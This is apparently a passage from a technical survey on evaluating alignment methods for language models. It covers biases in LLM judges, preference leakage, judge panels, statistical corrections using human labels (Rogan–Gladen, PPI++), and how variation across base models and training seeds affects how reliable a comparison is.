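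### Tone and factual errors

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue that judges reward style more than accuracy or safety. They asked four judges to give an overall verdict on Arena-Hard responses and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the tested models, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

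These correlations don't show that style caused the overall verdict. The judge gave the style grade and the verdict in the same reply, so its general impression could have shaped the style grade. A second experiment is more informative because the team edited one model's responses and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in every response lowered the score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Shortening the responses lowered it by 63%, though this may have removed useful content.

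The team also measured how DPO changed models already trained with SFT on different datasets. The table shows the changes in points, and its last three columns come from tests with known answers.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | Safety | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | −1.8 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 | −1.8 |

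The judged gains are much larger than the others, but points on different tests aren't equivalent. The model with the largest judged gain also had the largest safety gain, so the judged gains may reflect some real improvement. The loss of world knowledge in all three models is a better reason for concern, because a paper that reported only Arena-Hard would not have shown it. Feuer and colleagues caution that they studied one judged benchmark and a small set of edits, and that other judges or instructions might give different results.

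Newer judges are much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, whose labels depend on objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 66.7% for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, the two judges scored 83.2% and 84.8%. Judges may therefore have become less lenient towards factual errors since 2024, but their agreement with people's preferences has barely improved.

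### Preference for a judge's own outputs

A judge that often picks its own responses may be biased, or its responses may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes measuring self-preference by how much more often a judge picks its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

Awuni and colleagues applied similar reasoning to model families. Their Qwen judge strongly favoured responses from Qwen models, but so did the other judges, because those responses were good. The team therefore compared different judges on the same responses. Qwen responses received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. The average difference across four families was 6.7 points. Judges also tended to favour text they would have been likely to generate, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated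 family effect by 61%.

The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that it disappeared when judges didn't know who had produced an answer and the team controlled for quality. Labelling an answer as the judge's own raised its score, whether or not the label was true. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared responses of nearly equal quality and still found strong self-preference in several leading models.

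A judge's preference for one model family largely cancels out in a same-base comparison, because all the models belong to the same family. It matters more when papers compare finished models built on different bases. The median gap between adjacent models in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2 was 1.09 points, so a lift of 6.7 points could easily change the order.

### Preference leakage

Even when the compared models share a base model, the comparison can be biased if the judge is related to the source of the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this bias its name. A model trained on GPT-4o's responses picks up some of GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o as a judge may then reward that style. If so, part of the improvement credited to the method comes from making responses more like the judge's own.

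The team asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of Mistral 7B through SFT, each on one model's answers, and used all three models as judges. The leakage score for two copies compares each copy's win rate from its own teacher, w_own, with its win rate from the other copy's teacher, w_other:

leakage = average over the two copies of (w_own − w̄) / w̄, where w̄ = (w_own + w_other) / 2

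If each copy wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero score doesn't rule out leakage, because the formula detects only differences between judges, and GPT-4o and Llama could both overrate the same style. The pattern was similar when the team trained Qwen 2.5 14B instead of Mistral.

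The team then varied how the judge and the training data were related, using Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Source of the training signal | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| SFT on the judge's own responses | 23.6% |
| SFT on responses from a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| SFT on responses from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| SFT on responses from a more distant relative | 2.8% |
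| DPO on pairs that the judge had labelled | 5.2% |
| No training, with the judge's responses as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

In the DPO run, the related model only chose between existing responses, while for SFT it wrote them, so the lower score for DPO doesn't show that the DPO loss is less prone to leakage. The difference in scores still matters when comparing SFT on a model's responses with DPO on its labels, because the same judge could favour the SFT model more.

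Many of the preference papers discussed earlier trained models on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 graded, and used a GPT-4 model as the judge. Methods trained on the same pairs share the advantage of matching GPT-4's preferences, so it should partly cancel when we compare them, though the method that fits the grades more closely may still gain more. The advantage doesn't cancel in a comparison with the starting checkpoint, which may not have learned from those grades.

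Judges were close to chance at recognising responses from models that had learned from them, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three teachers a response came from 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling the judge about leakage didn't help. A better precaution is to add a judge from a developer whose models had no part in writing or grading the training data, and to report its results separately.

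### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that are specific to each one. How much this helps depends on ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel of k is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation (ρ) of 0.39 between judges' errors, which made its nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the panel's worth above about 2.6 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family or the prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. If ten judges each assess the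 same 100 pairs, the error bar should therefore be based on the 100 pairs, not the 1,000 votes.

Agreement among the judges on a panel also doesn't show that they agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters.

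| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

If judges and people were imperfect measures of the same thing, the three correlations in each row would be about equal. In the first two rows, judges agree with one another as much as people do, but their agreement with people is only 58% and 66% as strong as the agreement among people. The gap is much smaller for task quality, which raters could check against stated requirements.

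Larger panels came closer to human ratings. The team tested how well panels of different sizes matched the average of two people's ratings, compared with a third person. On task quality, two judges did better than one person. On the other two ratings, the team projected that even an unlimited panel of similar judges would fall short of one person. The projected shortfall is small. On linguistic acceptability, the reported angles correspond to correlations of roughly 0.40 for the panel and 0.43 for the person. The projection is extrapolated from only five judges, and it may not hold for English or for other tasks.

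The choice of judges can also change the result. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with different mixes of model families reversed or otherwise changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Papers should therefore report each judge's result as well as the average. An average alone would have hidden the judges' disagreement over Sun's truthfulness adapter. If all the judges favour the new method, its lead doesn't depend on one judge's bias, but checking for a bias they all share requires human labels.

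## Correcting judge error with human labels

Researchers can have people label a few hundred responses that a judge has also graded, estimate how often the judge is wrong, and adjust its scores on all the other responses. The labelled responses are called a calibration set, and an answer key can supply the labels where one exists. The adjustment removes much of the bias in a single model's score. But it can widen a false gap between two models, because the judge may make different errors on each.

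### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Suppose a judge marks each response right or wrong. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right responses that it marks right. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong responses that it marks wrong. Youden's J combines the two:

J = q₁ + q₀ − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks have nothing to do with the truth.

Let θ be a model's true accuracy. The judge passes a share q₁ of the right responses and a share 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so the model's expected score is

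p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = Jθ + (1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 66% with this judge, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge overrates models with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks gaps between models, here from 30 points to 18. The same equation holds for a win rate if "right" means that people prefer the new model's response.

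Papers more often report agreement, the share of responses on which the judge and people give the same verdict. Agreement alone isn't enough to trust a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 percentage points. Such a judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

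### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the model that scored 66%, it gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60, which is the true accuracy.

In practice, researchers have to estimate q₁ and q₀ from the calibration set, and this adds uncertainty. If the judge grades n responses, and the calibration set has m₁ right responses and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

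[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

More grades from the judge shrink only the first term, because the other two depend on the number of human labels. Because J² is in the denominator, a weak judge makes the corrected score very uncertain.

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction because it works even when the calibration and test sets have different shares of correct responses, as often happens when a team reuses old labels. In their simulations, they kept the test set's accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. The correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets.

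### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips the error rates and measures directly how far the judge's scores are from people's. In its plain form, prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's score on the unlabelled responses and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

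estimate = h + λ(p_rest − p_cal)

Here h is the share of calibration responses that people marked correct, p_cal is the judge's score on the same responses, and p_rest is its score on the rest. Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 removes the judge's scores from the estimate.

Suppose people mark 62% of a model's calibration responses right, while the judge passes 72% of those responses and 70% of the model's other responses. The judge's scores suggest that the calibration responses were slightly better than average, so the estimate should be a little below 62%. Plain PPI subtracts the full 2-point difference and gives 60%, while a λ of 0.5 subtracts half of it and gives 61%. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. With a poor judge, that λ is close to 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula divides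 by a J close to 0.

The labelled responses have to be a random sample from the model under test, because the correction is the judge's average error on that model's responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that if two models share one calibration set, and the judge is assumed to have the same error rates on both, the PPI++ estimate is unbiased only when λ equals 1/J. That value turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

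The table compares the options using the published variance formulas. It assumes a true accuracy of 60%, the judge from the earlier example, 200 human labels and 1,000 other responses that only the judge has graded.

| Estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | +6 | 1.5 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 3.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 0 | 5.0 |
| Plain PPI | 0 | 3.3 |
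| PPI++ | about 0 | 2.9 |

The raw score looks the most precise, but it is precise about the wrong number. Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge altogether.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ordering is general. With right-or-wrong labels and large samples, PPI++ has the lowest variance any such method can reach, and Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. In the paper's simulations with a judge sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

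They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as the calibration set. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to rule out much. The same calibration votes without any judge would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the textbook formula. So this test shows that PPI++ is much safer than Rogan–Gladen, but not that adding the judge's verdicts helped.

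### One correction applied to two models

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B are each right 60% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on both, but its specificity is 0.7 on A and 0.6 on B, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Judge's raw score | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
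| Both corrected with A's error rates | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.067 |
| Both corrected with B's error rates | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The judge creates a false gap of 4 points, and the shared correction increases it to 6.7 or 8. The reason is that q₀ cancels when we subtract one corrected score from the other, which leaves

corrected gap = (p_B − p_A) / J

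A shared correction therefore divides the raw gap by J. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, this correctly restores the true gap, which the judge had shrunk. But it can never change which model is ahead, so if the judge's bias has put the wrong model first, the correction widens that model's lead.

### Gemma and Qwen on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler measured this problem with two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key, so the true accuracies were known. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set.

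The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's responses, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one with no budget for labels. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The gaps in the table are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
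| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |

In biology, Gemma was almost 5 points better, but the raw scores put it 12 or 13 points behind. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4 points, so a reader would confidently conclude that the worse model was better. Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful.

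PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and its interval with Mistral Large (+0.059 to +0.237) narrowly missed the true value. Doubling the labels narrowed the interval but left the estimate at +0.142, so the interval missed by more. The judge was so inaccurate on Gemma's responses that PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled questions for that model. It probably overestimated the lead because Gemma happened to do better on those questions than on the rest.

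Most of the difference between the models was in sensitivity. In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and 74.6% of Gemma's. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, accepted 97.5% and 74.6%, respectively. Since two unrelated judges rejected the same share of Gemma's right answers, the cause is more likely to be how Gemma wrote its reasoning than a quirk of one judge. A preference for the judge's own family doesn't explain the difference either, because the Gemma judge accepted a smaller share of right answers from Gemma than from Qwen.

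Models built on different bases often structure arguments differently and make different kinds of mistakes, and either difference can change a judge's error rates. A model with a stronger base may also make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving ones that are harder for the judge to catch. The judge's error rates on last year's model are therefore a poor estimate of its error rates on a new model from another developer.

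### Checking whether the judge treats both models alike

Fiedler proposes that researchers report J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did for both judges in biology, researchers shouldn't use the same correction for both models. If J is low for either model, they should make a weaker claim whatever method they use.

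The mathematics results show that passing this check isn't enough. The intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The models were almost exactly equal, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 points behind with one judge and 8.9 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference.

One reason is that the difference in J misses an important kind of bias. When we correct model B with A's error rates, the error in B's score is

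[ θ_B (J_B − J_A) − (q₀,B − q₀,A) ] / J_A

The second term can be large even when the two values of J are equal. Suppose the judge is more lenient towards B, with a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.65 instead of 0.7. J is 0.6 for both models, so the check finds no difference. But if both models are right 60% of the time, the shared correction gives B a false lead of 8.3 points. We would expect this kind of leniency from a judge that favors one model's style.

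Something similar happened on engineering questions with Mistral Large as the judge. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity (0.64 on Gemma, 0.80 on Qwen) clearly excluded it. The true gap was 1.2 points, and the shared correction gave 20.8. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both, but requires a formal test only for the difference in J.

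### Two methods on the same base model

Starting from the same checkpoint removes some of these differences, since both models have the same pretraining and share many writing habits. The judge's error rates can still differ between the models, because alignment methods are meant to change how a model responds. If one method produces longer or more confident answers, a judge may miss more of the mistakes in them.

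A real improvement can have the same effect. Suppose the old method is right 60% of the time, and the judge has the same error rates as before. The new method fixes the most obvious mistakes and is right 65% of the time, but the judge catches only 60% of the subtler mistakes that remain. The raw scores are 66% and 72.5%, a gap of 6.5 points instead of 5. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the old method raises the gap to 10.8 points.

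Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that a calibration can fail on a different system even when the prompts are identical, because that system writes different kinds of responses. They calibrated a judge on one system's responses to Chatbot Arena prompts. For each of the other systems, they then used a small labelled sample to test whether the average difference between the labels and the calibrated scores was zero. The calibration passed for a copy of the original system, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful system, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on average.

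That is mildly encouraging for same-base comparisons, but the labels came from GPT-5, so the study doesn't show that the calibration would hold against human judgements. Also, with only 50 labels per method and the judge from the earlier examples, the test could easily miss a 5-point bias, which is larger than most gaps between preference methods.

Researchers who know what makes the judge's error rates vary can correct for it. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses, correcting each group, and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of responses. Grouping requires more human labels, since each group needs enough of its own, and it corrects only for differences between the groups.

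Safety tests are especially sensitive to small differences in the judge's error rates, because harmful responses are usually rare. Suppose an old method gives harmful responses to 2% of requests and a new one to 1%. A judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It reports rates of 4.7% and 3.9%, so halving the rate of harmful responses looks like a modest gain. If the judge wrongly flags 4% of the new method's harmless responses instead of 3%, it reports 4.9% for that method, and the safer method looks worse. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of how to verify that a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold when the judge makes errors.

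### How many labels a comparison needs

In Lee and colleagues' main example, about 200 labels are enough for a Rogan–Gladen interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge there passes 30% of responses and has a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the same formula needs roughly 570 labels to give an interval that narrow, even with unlimited grades from the judge.

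Comparing two methods takes many more labels than estimating one method's score. With 200 labels per method, the PPI++ standard error is 2.9 points for each method and about 4 points for the difference between them, if the two estimates are independent. Narrowing the interval for the difference to plus or minus 2 points would take more than 3,000 labels per method and correspondingly more judge grades. Labelling both methods' responses to the same prompts should reduce the number of labels needed, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores.

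Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. That is the usual situation in academic preference papers, where a GPT-4 model grades models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but not when a developer tests its newest model.

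The Rogan–Gladen correction may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Lee and colleagues compared it with using the same labels to score the model directly. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) must be at least about 0.71 for the correction to outperform direct scoring, even under the best conditions. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

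Researchers have to label some of a new model's responses to tell whether a shared correction is safe for it, which defeats the purpose of sharing, since the appeal is that a new model needs no new labels. Once they have those labels, they can use PPI++ instead. A better way to save labels is to have people and the judge compare the two methods' responses directly, because there is then only one win rate to correct and a single set of labelled pairs is enough.

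### When people disagree

All of these formulas treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that some rule settles their disagreements. That assumption is reasonable for school mathematics but much less so for questions about tone, helpfulness or values.

Even when there is no single right answer, a corrected win rate estimates how often people like the labellers would prefer one method's responses. A different group of labellers could produce a different result without either result being wrong, so a paper needs to report who its labellers were and how it combined their votes.

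The correction can't remove errors in the human labels themselves. If people randomly mislabel 10% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones, a true gap of 5 points between two methods appears as 4, even if people label every response. If the labellers favour long answers, an accurate correction reproduces that preference.

*BayesJudge* proves that labels that force people to pick a winner can't show how many pairs were really ties. A 60–40 split could mean that labellers had a clear preference on every pair. It could also mean that 90% of the pairs were ties, on which the forced choices split 60–40, and that one method's output was really better in only 6% of pairs and the other's in 4%. These cases have very different implications for whether a new method is worth adopting, and letting labellers answer "tie" is an easy way to tell them apart.

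*BayesJudge* keeps the disagreement between labellers instead of taking a majority vote. It estimates each labeller's pattern of errors and gives every pair of responses a probability that the first is better, the second is better or they tie. On a set of news summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers, these probabilities were less certain for pairs on which people disagreed more. The method must assume that each labeller is usually right and makes the same kinds of errors on every topic. When labellers disagree because they hold different values, it is unclear what "usually right" means.

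## How many base models and training runs a claim needs

One method can beat another by luck even when the judge makes no errors. Its score might have been lower with different test prompts, newly sampled responses, another training seed, or another base model. The usual error bar accounts for variation in the prompts and sampled responses, but not in the training runs and base models, which can matter more.

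### What the usual error bar covers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the n questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. With one response per question, the standard error of a model's average score is

standard error = √( (V_questions + V_responses) / n )

where V_questions is how much the model's expected score varies from one question to another, and V_responses is how much repeated responses to the same question vary. For right-or-wrong answers with an average of s, this equals √( s(1 − s)/n ). Sampling K responses per question divides V_responses by K but leaves V_questions unchanged, so beyond some point only more questions help.

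The sampling error formula estimates how much a trained model's score would change on new questions, not how much it would change after retraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared the two for a fine-tuning recipe. For a test of 1,000 questions, the formula gave a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

Repeating a test without retraining doesn't measure variation between training runs. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each test 30 times, first with ten reasoning strategies on one model and then with twelve models. They attributed the variance in scores on individual questions to one factor at a time, in a fixed order. The benchmark, the system, the question, their interactions, the repeat and the number of tokens together explained 75.2% of the variance across strategies and 73.3%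 across models, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Differences between whole repeats explained only 1.2% and 0.6%, respectively.

One run may still not be enough, even though repeats account for a small share of the variation. Averaging over a long test reduces random variation that is independent from question to question, but not a shift that affects a whole run. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. The decomposition involved no retraining, so it can't be used to estimate variation from training seeds or base models.

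### Variation between pretraining runs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured both sources of variation that the usual error bar leaves out. They used 75 one-billion-parameter models from the public DataDecide collection, with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes (pretraining datasets). They gave every model the same SFT and DPO training under two seeds, producing 150 models. A judge labelled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 prompts requesting harmful content. A model's score was the average share of responses that weren't refusals, so lower was better.

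A "base model" in this study is the final checkpoint of one pretraining run. The three base models for a recipe share their architecture, size and data, and differ only in the seed that set their initial weights and the order of the data. They are much more alike than Llama and Qwen, so the variation between them probably underestimates the variation between base models from different developers.

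The standard deviations were 3.5 points for the data recipe, 2.7 for the base model within a recipe, 2.1 for the post-training seed and 0.15 for the sampled responses. The usual formula would give a standard error of at most 0.9 points for 3,212 independent prompts. The study doesn't establish that base models vary more than post-training seeds, because the interval for the difference between their variances includes zero. The base model clearly mattered more than the seed on harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake.

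The standard error of a recipe's average score follows from these figures:

squared standard error = σ_B²/n_B + σ_P²/(n_B · n_P)

Here σ_B is the standard deviation across base models, and σ_P is the standard deviation across post-training seeds, including the tiny contribution from sampling. The team uses n_B base models with n_P seeds each, so the second denominator, n_B × n_P, is the total number of post-training runs. One base model with four seeds gives 2.7² + 2.1²/4, or about 8.4, and the square root is 2.9 points.

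| Base models | Seeds per base | Post-training runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1.0 |

Two runs on two base models give a smaller error than four runs on one, because extra seeds shrink only the formula's second term. With a single base model, no number of seeds brings the error below 2.7 points. The team could measure the designs in the first four rows, though the intervals around 2.9 and 2.4 overlap. The last row is extrapolated from the formula.

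An error of 3.4 points is about as large as the differences between the recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons gave the opposite order from each recipe's six-model average.

The sizes of these standard deviations depend partly on the judge. With a second judge, those for base models and seeds stayed similar, at 2.4 and 1.8 points, but the one for data recipes fell from 3.5 to 1.7. The first judge also missed many refusals. An audit of its labels lowered the average share of non-refusals from 52.8% to 27.8%, so a one-point difference in its scores doesn't correspond to a one-point difference in actual behaviour.

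### When two methods share the same base models

The figures in the table are errors in one recipe's average score, whereas a comparison of alignment methods needs the error in a difference. If both methods start from the same base models, a base that generally refuses more improves both scores, and its effect cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the interaction, meaning that the new method may gain more on some bases than on others. Let σ_G be the standard deviation of the method's true gain from one base to another. If the two methods have the same seed variation, then for the difference between them

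squared standard error = σ_G²/n_B + 2σ_P²/(n_B · n_P)

The 2 is there because each method has its own training runs. We can't estimate σ_G from the jailbreak study because that requires at least two alignment methods on several base models, and all 150 of the study's models went through the same method. The next table uses the study's seed variation of 2.1 points and two invented values of σ_G.

| Shared bases | Seeds per method on each base | Error if the gain is the same on every base | Error if the gain varies by 2 points |
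|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The error would be much larger, at 4.8 points, if each method instead had one run on its own base. Spreading four runs over four bases never gives a larger error than running four seeds on one base, and it gives a smaller error whenever the gain varies between bases.

A claim about a particular base model needs only the seed term. With this seed variation, detecting a true gain of 2 points with 80% probability still takes about 18 runs of each method, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 70. Li's oxRL comparison had five runs per method, and its correction for 19 tests made detection harder.

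A handful of bases leaves a general claim quite uncertain, because researchers also have to estimate σ_G from them. In the constructed example at the start, the new method gained 3 points on B1 and 4 on B2. Even if both gains were exact, a standard 95% interval for the average gain over similar bases would run from −2.9 to 9.9. Adding a third base with a gain of 2 would narrow it to between 0.5 and 5.5. These intervals assume that the bases are a random sample, which is doubtful when researchers choose the two or three most popular open models.

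In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) give a real example of how differences between base models cancel when each model is compared with its own starting checkpoint. They pretrained BERT, an early language model, 25 times with different seeds and measured gender bias as the correlation between each model's treatment of occupations and real employment statistics. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. After they trained each model further on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped, it ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. The two ranges overlap, but the paired comparison showed an average reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

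Their test redraws the pretraining runs and the test examples at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference 1,000 times. For a paired comparison, it uses the same draws on both sides. The team also compared these models with 25 others trained on the altered text from the start, so the two groups had no base models in common. The second group was less biased by about 0.07. Ignoring either source of chance would have made this result look stronger than it was. The p-value was 0.132 when the test redrew both the pretraining runs and the examples, but 0.053 when it redrew only the examples and 0.005 when it redrew only the runs.

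### Why seed variation has to be measured each time

The 2.1-point figure applies to one recipe and one test. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five post-training pipelines on three models with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across the 15 combinations, a sixfold difference. Since the number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, a team that borrowed the wrong value could misjudge that number by a factor of 40.

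A few pilot runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, estimated this variation from six runs and warns that the resulting seed requirements are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Standard theory supports this warning, since six runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points give a 95% interval of 1.3 to 5.2 points for the true standard deviation.

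Varying the seed may not capture the variation that comes from collecting new training data. In the jailbreak study, the post-training seed set only the order of the training examples, so the 2.1 points exclude the effect of collecting new examples. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) separated seed effects from data effects for models trained to operate websites, using three independent sets of training data with eight seeds each. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance in any of three settings, and most of the rest came from the data and from unexplained differences between runs. Drawing subsets from one batch instead of collecting independent batches halved the measured standard deviation in the hardest setting. A preference-optimisation team that reshuffles the same pairs five times could underestimate its uncertainty in the same way.

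### Paired and clustered prompts

Two methods usually answer the same prompts, and researchers can use this to measure the difference more precisely. They subtract one method's score from the other's on each prompt, then calculate the standard error of those differences. If a and b are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the methods' scores on individual prompts, then

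paired standard error = √( a² + b² − 2rab )

On AlpacaEval 2, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of 2.4 points if they are treated as independent, but 1.7 if their correlation is 0.5. Readers can account for the correlation only if a paper publishes it or the score on each prompt, and Miller recommends that papers report the paired standard errors.

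Pairing helps more when the two models behave similarly. In the jailbreak study, the refusal patterns of two models with the same base but different post-training seeds correlated at 0.984 across prompts, after correction for sampling noise. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data used in SFT, the correlation between models from the same base fell to 0.558. Pairing may therefore help much less in a comparison of two alignment methods with different data than in a comparison of two seeds of one method.

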